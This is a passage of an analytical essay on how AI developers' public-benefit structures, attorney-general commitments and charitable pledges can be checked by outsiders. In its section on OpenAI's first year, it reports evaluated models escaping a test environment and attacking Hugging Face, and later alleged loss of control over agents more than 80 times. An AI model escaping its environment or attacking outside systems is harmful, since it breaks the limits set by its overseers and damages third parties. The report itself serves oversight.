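A company can also meet every deadline with a report that gives outsiders nothing to check. Cape Commons Brewing, a New York start-up that brewed very little beer in 2013, wrote in its report for that year that "we benefited society simply by trying to exist as a company" (reprinted in Nonprofit Quarterly's *About Those Ahem Benefit Corporations*). A count like Murray's would include this report as compliant. Another company, Nella Terra Cellars, named "John Franco" as its third-party standard. Murray could not say whether that broke the law, because no court had decided what makes a standard credible.

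Companies tend to comply well with duties that have a yes-or-no answer. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (2026) found that firms were quick to publish sustainability reports and to adopt named reporting frameworks. The quality of a report's contents is harder to legislate for. The model act mostly calls for narrative descriptions of how a company pursued its public benefit, how much it achieved and what got in the way. Delaware requires objective facts, which is better, but lets the company withhold them from the public.

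Minnesota's complete set of filings lets researchers study what reports contain. David Lucas of Syracuse University used computer text analysis on all the reports from 2016 to 2022. According to Connor, companies certified by B Lab wrote the most extensive reports, followed by uncertified companies that mentioned B Lab. A long report may still measure nothing, so *Mandatory ambiguity* (2026), which extends the period to 2024, also scores quality. Researchers designed a scale with five dimensions and had a language model apply it to each report. They found that certification increased both length and quality. The finding may not hold elsewhere, since *Sustainable but Not Accountable* (2025), a similar study of benefit corporations in Italy, found generally low quality and only a limited effect from certification.

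B Lab's certificate is separate from the benefit corporation's legal form, and ordinary companies can apply too. For years, the first step was to score at least 80 points on an assessment of how the company treats its workers, customers, suppliers, communities and the environment. Strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. The standards B Lab adopted in 2025 add minimum requirements, a change The Good Lobby (2024) described as raising the ambition needed to qualify.

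Certification gives a PBC an outside check that the law does not require. But B Lab charges the companies it certifies an annual fee based on revenue, which in 2015 ranged from $500 to more than $50,000. Murray warns that unregulated standard-setters could fail as credit-rating agencies did in the 2008 financial crisis. The standards also cover the general conduct of a business, so an AI developer would still need its own metric for how widely it had shared the value of its technology.

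To fix empty reports, Murray proposes that each company, or the organization whose standard it uses, choose a few quantities and report the same ones for perhaps five years, so that a board can't switch to whichever number has improved. Murray prefers that the standard-setter choose, because companies using the same standard could then be compared. A single list for all companies would work badly, since a brewery and a software company have little in common.

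### How easily a company can leave

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary business. The next month it became a benefit corporation with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". It gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing the change. In November 2024 it joined the lawsuit against OpenAI and described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation, a claim it was still making in May 2025.

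This chronology comes from the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, grades developers. The index's summer 2025 edition had still listed xAI as a benefit corporation, more than a year after it stopped being one. Nevada requires benefit corporations to publish annual reports, so a missing report might have alerted someone, though it would be very weak evidence of a change in status if missing reports are as common as they were in Murray's sample.

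Delaware has made it easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation. Its law once required a two-thirds vote of the shares to adopt or abandon the form, and investors who opposed adopting it could have a court set a fair price for their shares (appraisal rights). Amendments in 2020 removed these votes and rights from Section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), and the section now covers only mergers with nonprofits. A company can now drop its public benefit through an ordinary charter amendment, which needs the board's approval and a majority of the shares unless the charter requires more.

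The 2020 amendments also gave directors more legal protection. Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit against the public benefit. A director without a conflict who fails to balance them has not acted in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. The shareholding threshold now applies to all lawsuits over the balancing duty.

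One argument for the easier exit is that companies may be more willing to try the form if they can leave it. The amendments also removed the two-thirds vote for joining. Companies that want a firmer commitment can write one into their charters, and *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) examined whether they do. It compares the 19 PBCs that are or have been publicly traded, excluding shell companies formed to buy other businesses, with ordinary companies of similar size. Some of the PBCs' charters contained little commitment. Dammann suggests that law firms may have lacked experience with the form, and advises regulators to hold back while practice develops. Inexperience is a less convincing explanation for AI developers, which can afford any lawyer.

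### Whether the form was ever meant to measure results

Michael Dorff, one of the two lawyers who wanted more detail in OpenAI's charter, has defended the benefit corporation form in a book. In *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, Joo (2026) quotes his view that the statutes are "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools", meaning that they help people who already care about a mission keep to it. According to B Lab's *Benefit Corporations* page, the form also gives directors legal protection when they pursue a mission. If the form is meant to support and protect such people, its lack of metrics is not a defect.

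Joo agrees with Dorff's description but is less happy about what it implies. Courts rarely stop directors from putting social goals ahead of profit, although the case for benefit corporations rests on the idea that ordinary company law forbids it. *A Strong First Step* (2026) explains that judges defer to directors' business decisions in ordinary companies, whether the complaint is about too much attention to profit or too little, and that they show the same deference in suits against benefit corporations. Most directors therefore already had much of the freedom that the form is meant to provide. The extra protection probably matters most when a company is for sale, since Delaware courts can then require an ordinary board to seek the best price.

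AI companies also claim more for the benefit corporation form in public than Dorff's defence of it supports. The Future of Life Institute's summary of OpenAI's restructuring announcement says the new PBC is "required to advance its stated mission". Delaware law requires its directors to balance that mission against other interests, and accepts almost any balance they strike with care. xAI went further by invoking its benefit corporation status in court after giving it up. A company that presents the form as an obligation invites outsiders to treat it as evidence of good conduct, which a legal protection for directors cannot provide.

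A dispute in early 2026 showed how much freedom PBC status leaves a company. The US Department of War offered Anthropic and OpenAI contracts that gave it wide discretion over how it used their models. Anthropic refused because it wanted protections against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed, with an additional restriction, and maintains that its contract has stronger safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work. The Grunin Center concludes that PBC status did not constrain the companies in this case, but notes that one comparison cannot show that it never would. Each company could defend its decision as serving its stated mission, so knowing that both were PBCs would not have helped an outsider predict what either would do.

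## OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general and its foundation's spending

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained about 20 commitments from OpenAI before they let its business become a PBC. These commitments require much more than Delaware's ordinary rule, under which a PBC must report to its stockholders every two years.

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, according to Fortune (2026). The foundation still controls the company because it holds the Class N shares, whose owner appoints the directors.

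### What OpenAI agreed to

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's nonprofit, dated 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection with nearly the same terms.

Several of the agreement's terms protect the foundation's control. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that carry a vote on directors. The foundation can also remove directors, although campaigners at Not For Private Gain pointed out that this right is not exclusive.

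When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of foundation board members can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve on that board.

The company must also give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, and must publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission".

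In a press release, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta wrote that the concessions would ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI prioritizes safety. He also wrote that OpenAI would stay in California. Only the promise to stay in California is easy to check.

### Which terms an outsider can check

| Term | What would count as failure | Who could tell |
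|---|---|---|
| One more director serves only on the foundation's board | No such director a year after the restructuring | Anyone |
| Both headquarters stay in California | A move out of the state | Anyone |
| The company publishes the OpenAI Charter | The charter disappears | Anyone |
| 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California | Consent without notice | The attorney general |
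| Most of the company's directors are independent | No independent majority | The company's board, which decides who is independent |
| The company supplies what the foundation reasonably needs | Unclear | The foundation's board, which has the last word on what is reasonable |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety matters | A director weighs profit | The directors themselves |
| Yearly reports demonstrate progress | A missing report; "progress" has no definition | Anyone for a missing report, nobody for progress |

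The director term is the only one that combines a number, a deadline and a result that anyone can look up. But its reference to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) is ambiguous. If "current" means in office when the parties signed, an existing director had to leave the company's board. If it means in office at the deadline, OpenAI could appoint somebody new.

The notice term is also exact, but the foundation must notify only the attorney general, and nobody has to publish the notice. An outsider who saw a new mission in the company's charter would have to ask Bonta's office whether the foundation had given notice before the change.

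The duty to consider only the mission concerns what directors have in mind when they decide, so neither a disaster nor a safe year would prove whether they had weighed profit. OpenAI has also not publicly explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

The reporting term has no unit, baseline or minimum for progress, so OpenAI could comply by reporting very little progress. It also has no publication date, so "at least annually" might mean by 28 October 2026, by the end of the calendar year, or some months after the end of the first full year.

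### Who can enforce the terms

Bonta's office and the nonprofit are the only parties to the memorandum. They agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore can't loosen these terms privately the way it reportedly loosened its profit cap.

The memorandum includes no fine and no automatic consequence for a breach. During the 21 days' notice, Bonta can study a proposed change with experts the foundation must pay for, but he cannot veto it. To stop the change, he would have to persuade OpenAI or a judge. He also has some leverage because his decision not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. In May 2026, a coalition of Californian labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the deal. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI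 Coalition* (2026), one coalition member saw growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from him.

The foundation's board could also undo much of the arrangement by giving up the Class N shares. The foundation keeps its control of the company and its approval rights only while it holds those shares. Bonta would presumably receive 21 days' notice, because giving them up would change who controls the company. But most of the people deciding whether to release the company from the foundation's control would also be directors of the company.

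In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025). Private enforcement is much less certain. The jury in *Musk v. Altman* found only that Elon Musk had sued too late, so its verdict does not settle whether a founder who sued promptly could have won. The attorneys general can act either way, because supervising charities is part of their job.

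### The first year

On 9 September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board without joining the company's. His appointment met the director deadline about six weeks early, at least on the looser reading of "current". But nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, including two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July. The term required one additional director and set no minimum share of the board, so OpenAI could comply while adding more shared directors than separate ones.

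A few days before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a term-by-term review of OpenAI's compliance. Its contributors are lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring, so they had no reason to be generous. They rated five of the 20 commitments "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", meaning that they had seen no sign of a breach but could not confirm compliance. They rated three "potentially noncompliant", one partly compliant and one uncertain, and thought it too early to judge the other two, which concern the new director and the yearly report. After ten months, these critics could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments but could not show that OpenAI had broken any.

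Whether most of OpenAI's directors are independent depends on the definition. Sam Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so most are independent if the test is only employment. But six of the foundation's ten directors at the time, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Vélez and Vince lead companies that are OpenAI customers. The company's board decides whether such ties compromise a director's independence, and it has not published its standard.

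An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was a harder test of the safety terms. Models it was evaluating had escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The company took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack.

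Not For Private Gain rated the mission-only duty "potentially noncompliant" partly because of these events. They are strong evidence of poor safety practice but much weaker evidence that the duty was breached, since engineers may have made the mistakes without any director weighing profit against safety. To judge whether it was breached, an outsider would need to know what the directors and the Safety and Security Committee had heard, and when.

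The little the public knows about the committee comes from the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. *Public Good or Private Gain?*, by the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026), compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve tensions between mission and market in favour of financial interest. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against that conclusion, but the delays do not refute it, because he did not reveal how long they lasted or what they cost.

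In November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the foundation and the company as defendants. He filed it in the San Francisco court that would hear disputes over the memorandum, but he sued under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which let him seek civil penalties that the memorandum does not provide.

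Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted communications. In the memorandum, OpenAI had promised his office timely information about its operations in connection with regular meetings. If he is right, even an official with subpoena power and a written promise of information has struggled to find out what happened. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

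### The yearly report

OpenAI had not published its first report on progress towards the mission when Not For Private Gain completed its review, and there was still no sign of one by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring. OpenAI is late on the strictest reading of "at least annually" but still has time on looser ones.

Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to cover eight topics. The table shows how much of each was already public in September 2026.

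| Topic | What was public |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | No definition; the contract giving the committee its approval right is unpublished |
| When the committee has used its powers | Kolter's testimony about two formal delays |
| What staff and money the committee has | No sign of dedicated staff |
| How the committee learns of incidents | Only that it would oversee the Hugging Face investigation |
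| How directors handle their duties to two boards | A requirement for annual training, with no confirmation that it took place |
| How OpenAI would stop competing and assist a rival close to AGI | The promise is still in the charter, without a plan |
| Whether the foundation keeps control after a stock market listing | No confirmation |
| Which directors count as independent, and why | No list or standard |

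A report that answered all these questions would make the foundation's oversight much easier to judge. Most answers would be facts that outsiders could compare from year to year, such as the number of delayed releases. Not For Private Gain specifically asked for numbers on the committee's resources, because a general description of support can stay the same while the support shrinks.

The eight topics cover control and safety, though, and OpenAI could address each one fully without showing whether AGI "benefits all of humanity". None covers who has gained from OpenAI's technology, how much, or compared with what. Not For Private Gain separately asks OpenAI to defend the speed and direction of the foundation's spending. The attorneys general could have attached a list of required figures to the reporting term, but they didn't, so OpenAI will choose how to measure itself, as any PBC board in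 Delaware can.

### The Report Card and OpenAI's account

A year after the deal, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades OpenAI on its duties under the law and the memorandum. It appears to be the work of EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that wrote to Bonta in May. The *Report Card* quotes that letter as "our" letter, and the passage matches the coalition's own summary almost word for word.

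On nonprofit control and board governance, the assessment concludes that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The point about the minimum is fair, since two separate directors out of 11 can't outvote the rest. The assessment is less fair in describing Christiano's appointment as a last-minute move that "just barely" met the deadline, since OpenAI made it six weeks early. It more reasonably notes that the appointment came soon after the Hugging Face attack.

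The writers also list business dealings that the trial revealed. Altman holds more than $2 billion in personal stakes across roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. Outsiders cannot score any of this as a breach, because the memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and OpenAI has not published the details of its own.

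The Report Card's main verdict on safety is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams. For the same year, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "compliant" with the term on keeping its mission unchanged. OpenAI did drop safety from the mission statement on its tax forms, one of six changes that Fortune counted across nine filings. But the memorandum's term covers the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so rewording the tax forms does not breach it. The verdicts differ because the Report Card judged OpenAI's general direction, while Not For Private Gain judged compliance with a specific term.

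OpenAI has given its account piecemeal, in testimony and announcements. In August 2026 it said it would adopt new safeguards and slow model training, and it paused some work on Astra, its next model, until that work met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Taylor, the chairman, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That description is odd because the nonprofit's board can stop a release, and it suggests that OpenAI's leaders expect the foundation to be judged mainly on its giving.

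### What the foundation has promised and paid

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to two programmes, one for life sciences and curing diseases and the other, AI resilience, for practical ways of reducing AI's risks. The commitment has no deadline, so the foundation could spend almost nothing this decade without breaking it. Spending the money over five years would mean $5 billion a year, and over 25 years $1 billion a year.

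A tax filing that The New York Times obtained gives the first official figures for the foundation's wealth. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations during 2025, less than the $50 million it had committed that year to one programme, the People-First AI Fund, which supports nonprofits and community groups.

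The foundation's giving grew in 2026. In March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment without a date | $25 billion | 15% |
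| 5% of assets, for comparison | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| Planned spending in the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Grants approved in about eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Money paid in the same months | Several hundred million dollars | Below 0.6% |
| Grants awarded in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |

The March plan is the most testable of the foundation's promises because it has both an amount and a deadline. Whether the foundation has already kept it depends on whether "spend" means approving grants or paying them. The foundation approved $1 billion in grants several months before the deadline, but in December its payments were still some way short of that amount. Payments are the better measure because a charity can approve a grant now and pay it over many years.

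### Whether 5% is a fair comparison

American law requires private foundations to pay out 5% of their assets each year. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which "is not private", according to a New York Times passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It does apply to the Gates Foundation and the Lilly Endowment, which are private and have fewer assets than the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain compares the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion plan with the 5% requirement and finds that it falls far short.

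Any judgment of the 2025 figure should also allow for timing. The foundation started that year with about $14 million and gave away $41 million, nearly three times as much. It received its new stake only at the end of October. If the $167 billion is counted for just the last 65 days of the year, the foundation's average assets for 2025 were about $30 billion, and it gave away about 0.14% of them. A 5% payout would have been about $1.5 billion. The foundation did not hire its first full-time staff until March 2026, and it could hardly have given away that much well without them.

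Timing explains much less about 2026. Even if the foundation has paid out $900 million, that is only about 0.5% of what it held at the start of the year.

The other defence is that the foundation can't sell its assets on a stock exchange, because they are shares in an unlisted company. The $26.8 billion in rights is even harder to turn into cash. But private investors buy OpenAI shares. They invested $122 billion in the company in March 2026, and 5% of the foundation's assets would have been about 7% of that sum. They might not have bought shares from the foundation, though, because the company wanted their money for itself. The foundation would not necessarily have lost control by selling, because its control rests on the Class N shares rather than its 26% stake.

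A better argument for waiting is that the shares have been gaining value. After the March investment, Not For Private Gain put the stake at between $190 billion and $221.5 billion, depending on how much new shares had diluted it. That is at least $50 billion more than the equity was worth three months earlier, or about six times a 5% payout. If the foundation had sold shares in January, it would have missed the increase on those shares.

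The gain could also reverse. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before. Altman said in August that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he believes that, money for AI resilience is worth more now than in ten years, when the foundation might be richer but the danger might have passed or already caused harm.

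These percentages all depend on a valuation that outsiders can't check. EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation before any stock market listing, partly to establish whether the nonprofit had received what it was owed. A listing would give the shares a public price and weaken the excuse that they are hard to sell.

Even if the foundation paid out more, its grants might only replace money that OpenAI's company would have spent anyway. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, and Not For Private Gain notes that they appeared to be contributing from their businesses. If OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid for its own membership, the foundation's grant saved the company money and added nothing to RAISE US. The same problem could arise with OpenAI's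 proposal that AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their shares. OpenAI has not explained whether its 5% would come from new shares, which would dilute every investor, or from the foundation's shares.

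## Anthropic's public benefit report and share fund

OpenAI has yet to publish its first yearly report to the public, but Anthropic has published one. Delaware law requires Anthropic to report only to its stockholders, but the company made its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) public, and its president, Daniela Amodei, promises a new edition every year. In October 2026, Anthropic also promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, with more to follow if the company grows.

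### Five pillars

Anthropic's charter names one public benefit, which is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity gains in the long term. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". That version named three kinds of improvement that somebody could try to measure, whereas the new one adds "long term", which makes it easier to put off any test.

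The report divides this purpose into five pillars, which Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page defines in a sentence each.

| Pillar | What Anthropic means by it |
|---|---|
| 1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm |
| 2. AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, which industry norms sustain and regulators enforce |
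| 3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace |
| 4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | AI brings unprecedented growth, and the wealth lets every person pursue a good life |
| 5. AI's benefits are shared by everyone | Transformative benefits reach people everywhere, and the opportunities AI creates "are distributed" |

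The assessment has three pages on each of the first two pillars and two pages on each of the others. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, wrote the closing commentary, and an appendix follows.

All five pillars describe states of the world that might not come about even if Anthropic did everything right. Some could also come about without its help. For example, democracies might lead in AI because of Google and OpenAI. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem in her foreword, writing that Anthropic directly controls the outcomes in some areas but can succeed in others only with partners. To judge the company, a reader therefore needs to know how much of any progress would not have happened without it.

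The fifth pillar, on sharing AI's value, is loosely defined. Opportunities "are distributed" even if most go to one city, and "people everywhere" could mean most people in every country or a few people in each.

Anthropic has written more exact aims for its Beneficial Deployments team, which works on health, science, education and economic opportunity. The education aim on the team's page, *Beneficial Deployments*, is to "enable every child, everywhere, to read, write, and reason". This is an outcome that could be tracked with literacy figures governments already collect. But the aim has no deadline, and literacy depends far more on schools and governments than on any AI company.

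### What the numbers count

Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, and that the report offers "concrete proof". Her foreword gives several figures relevant to the fifth pillar, and two more come from other sources. *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that 25,000 organisations use the company's Claude for Nonprofits service. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers.

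| Figure | Type | Comparison given | What would show a benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The World Health Organization's Africa office writes its Ebola situation report in under an hour | Outcome for the office's staff | Up to a full day before | Faster treatment or fewer infections |
| Dashboards in Burkina Faso flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases | Output | None | More patients treated in time |
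| Of more than 6,000 women who came for prenatal care there, 1,762 gave birth with a health worker present | Neither: it measures a need | None | A rise in that proportion |
| Security staff used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws | Output | None | Flaws repaired before anyone exploited them |
| 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries told Anthropic what they want from AI | Neither: it is the size of a survey | None | Evidence about people who have no access |
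| 25,000 nonprofits use Claude for Nonprofits | Output | None | Services they could not otherwise have provided |
| $200 million for work on AI and jobs | Input | None | Better jobs or higher incomes |

The Ebola figure is the best of these because it includes a baseline and describes a change for particular people, but it does not measure any effect on patients. If officials read the situation report once a day, finishing it in the morning instead of the evening may not change what they do.

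The Burkina Faso birth data could provide a baseline for measuring later progress. Fewer than 30% of the women had a recorded birth with a health worker present, and a team working with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, is investigating why. Some of the others may not have given birth yet, or the clinics may have lost their records. Once the team knows, the proportion could be corrected, and a later edition of the report could say whether it had risen. The 1,762 births are not evidence that Claude has helped any of these women so far.

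Outsiders can check the count of 33,000 flaws, because the people who maintain the software can confirm whether each one was real and serious. But a company with a target for this count could meet it by searching old programs that nobody uses.

The survey has a different weakness. It covers many countries, but everyone who answered already uses Claude, so it leaves out non-users, who matter most for a pillar about reaching everyone.

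Amodei presents her figures as achievements but gives no targets that Anthropic could have missed. The figures are also examples, so they don't show how many similar projects produced nothing. Some of the best evidence may come from the organisations that use Claude. Scott Burns, who runs the Montgomery County Food Bank in Texas, told Gamboa that Claude had saved his organisation enough money to feed more people. That would be a measured outcome if he gave a figure, such as households served per $1,000 before and after the food bank started using Claude.

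Murray proposes that benefit corporations report the same few quantities for about five years, an approach that would suit this report well. Anthropic has promised to publish annually, so from 2027 readers will be able to see which of the 2026 figures are reported again and whether any that stopped improving have been replaced with a more favorable narrative.

### How independent the Long-Term Benefit Trust is

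The Trust provides the closest thing to an outside view in the report. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust holds Class T shares, which bring no income but generally let it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

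*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post by Anthropic's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains why the founders wanted a legal structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit. The founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful while laws and norms did little to restrain its developers.

The trustees appear firmly independent of investors. In a July 2026 announcement about Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Anthropic described them as independent of management and investors, with no equity. They are less independent of the founders. A company controlled by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Class T shares have no vote on those matters.

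Before the flotation, the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised a concern about a clause that let a large enough majority of stockholders override the Trust. Anthropic had published neither the size of that majority nor the Trust's agreement, and the post suggested that Amazon and Google might hold enough shares to reach it. The new share structure reduces this risk, because the company's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. Insiders now hold the power to override the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

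The Trust is still not a verifier of the report. A verifier would recount the software flaws and ask the World Health Organization how long its Ebola reports take. The trustees write a commentary, and they chose most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* maintains that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions. The trustees could say each year how often the two did conflict and which one the board chose, which no auditor could do.

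If the Trust fails to act, outsiders have little recourse. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told TIME that PBC status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Amodei was more optimistic in May 2026, when she told the Associated Press that the PBC form helps investors, employees and outsiders to understand the company's intentions and "hold us accountable to them". The report helps people understand those intentions, but holding the company to account would also require a consequence for not following them.

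### A fund that Anthropic owns

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed to go public. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would receive 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The money might go to large donations or to direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who have lost income because of AI.

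The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. When Anthropic moves shares into the fund, it is transferring them to its own subsidiary, so the public gains nothing until the fund gives something away. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a separate nonprofit, and state attorneys general can sue if it misuses its assets. An owner normally controls its LLC, so Anthropic's board would decide what the fund does unless the company gives that power to someone else. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted three days after the announcement that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money.

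In late October, the fund still needed stockholders' approval, which Gamboa reported would come after the flotation. If an ordinary majority is enough, the founders can approve the fund with their 50.1%, without the new investors' votes. By 23 November, Canelakes was already describing 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion, as the fund's stake. Either stockholders had approved the fund by then, or Anthropic had set the shares aside in advance.

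The fund has no stated payout timetable, and the 5% annual payout rule for private foundations doesn't cover an LLC. That rule would require about $3.7 billion a year on $74 billion. The fund could hold its shares for 20 years and give away nothing without breaking any promise Anthropic has made about it.

Anthropic has promised that none of the equity in the LLC will go to lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. A single political donation from the fund would break that promise, and American campaign records might reveal it. But the promise covers only the fund, so Anthropic can still spend its own cash on politics.

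### What "every 50% increase" means

The board's extra 2% depends on the baseline and on how the steps are counted, but the announcement didn't specify either. *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's machine-written audit of the news coverage, pointed out both omissions.

Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion. The first step comes at $1.5 trillion on any reading. If each step is 50% above the last one, the second comes at $2.25 trillion and the third at about $3.4 trillion. If each step is 50% of the baseline, the second comes at $2 trillion and the third at $2.5 trillion. The table assumes that the board adds the full 2% each time and that no other share issues dilute the fund.

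| Value as a multiple of the baseline | Additions if steps compound | Fund's stake | Additions if each step is half the baseline | Fund's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 7% | 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 1 | 7% | 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 2 | 9% | 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 3 | 11% | 8 | 21% |
| 10 | 5 | 15% | 18 | 41% |
| 25 | 7 | 19% | 48 | 101% |

The last row is a good reason to think Anthropic intends the steps to compound. If they didn't, a company worth 25 times its baseline would owe the fund more shares than exist. That growth is extreme, but a fund designed for transformative AI ought to allow for it. Anthropic could make clear which reading is correct by publishing a table like this one.

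Whether the board can add shares now depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's last private funding round, the first step comes at about $1.45 trillion. The stock closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). If 846.8 million shares are 5% of the company, there are about 16.9 billion shares in all, and the company is worth about $1.51 trillion at that price. The board could therefore add 2% now, worth about $30 billion. If the baseline is instead the offer price of $83, the first step comes at $124.50 a share, and the board can't add anything yet.

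"Value" also needs a definition. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale alongside it. New investment raises a company's total value even if its share price stays the same. It also dilutes the fund's stake. If Anthropic issued 10% more shares and gave none to the fund, a 5% stake would fall to about 4.5%. A rule based on the share price, averaged over several months, would avoid counting new investment as growth and would stop a brief spike from triggering an addition.

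But even a perfect definition would not make the additions falsifiable, because they are "at the board's discretion". Suppose the company's value grows to about $14 trillion, ten times its value at the offer price. The fund's stake would be worth about $5.8 trillion at 41%, $2.1 trillion at 15%, and $700 billion if the board never adds a share. Anthropic would have kept its pledge in each case, because only the original 5% is firm. Under the Windfall Clause, by comparison, a signatory automatically owes higher payments once its profit passes the threshold.

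The fund improves on the Windfall Clause in one way. It holds shares, so Anthropic cannot shrink the public's portion by spending its profit on data centres, as a company could under a formula based on profit.

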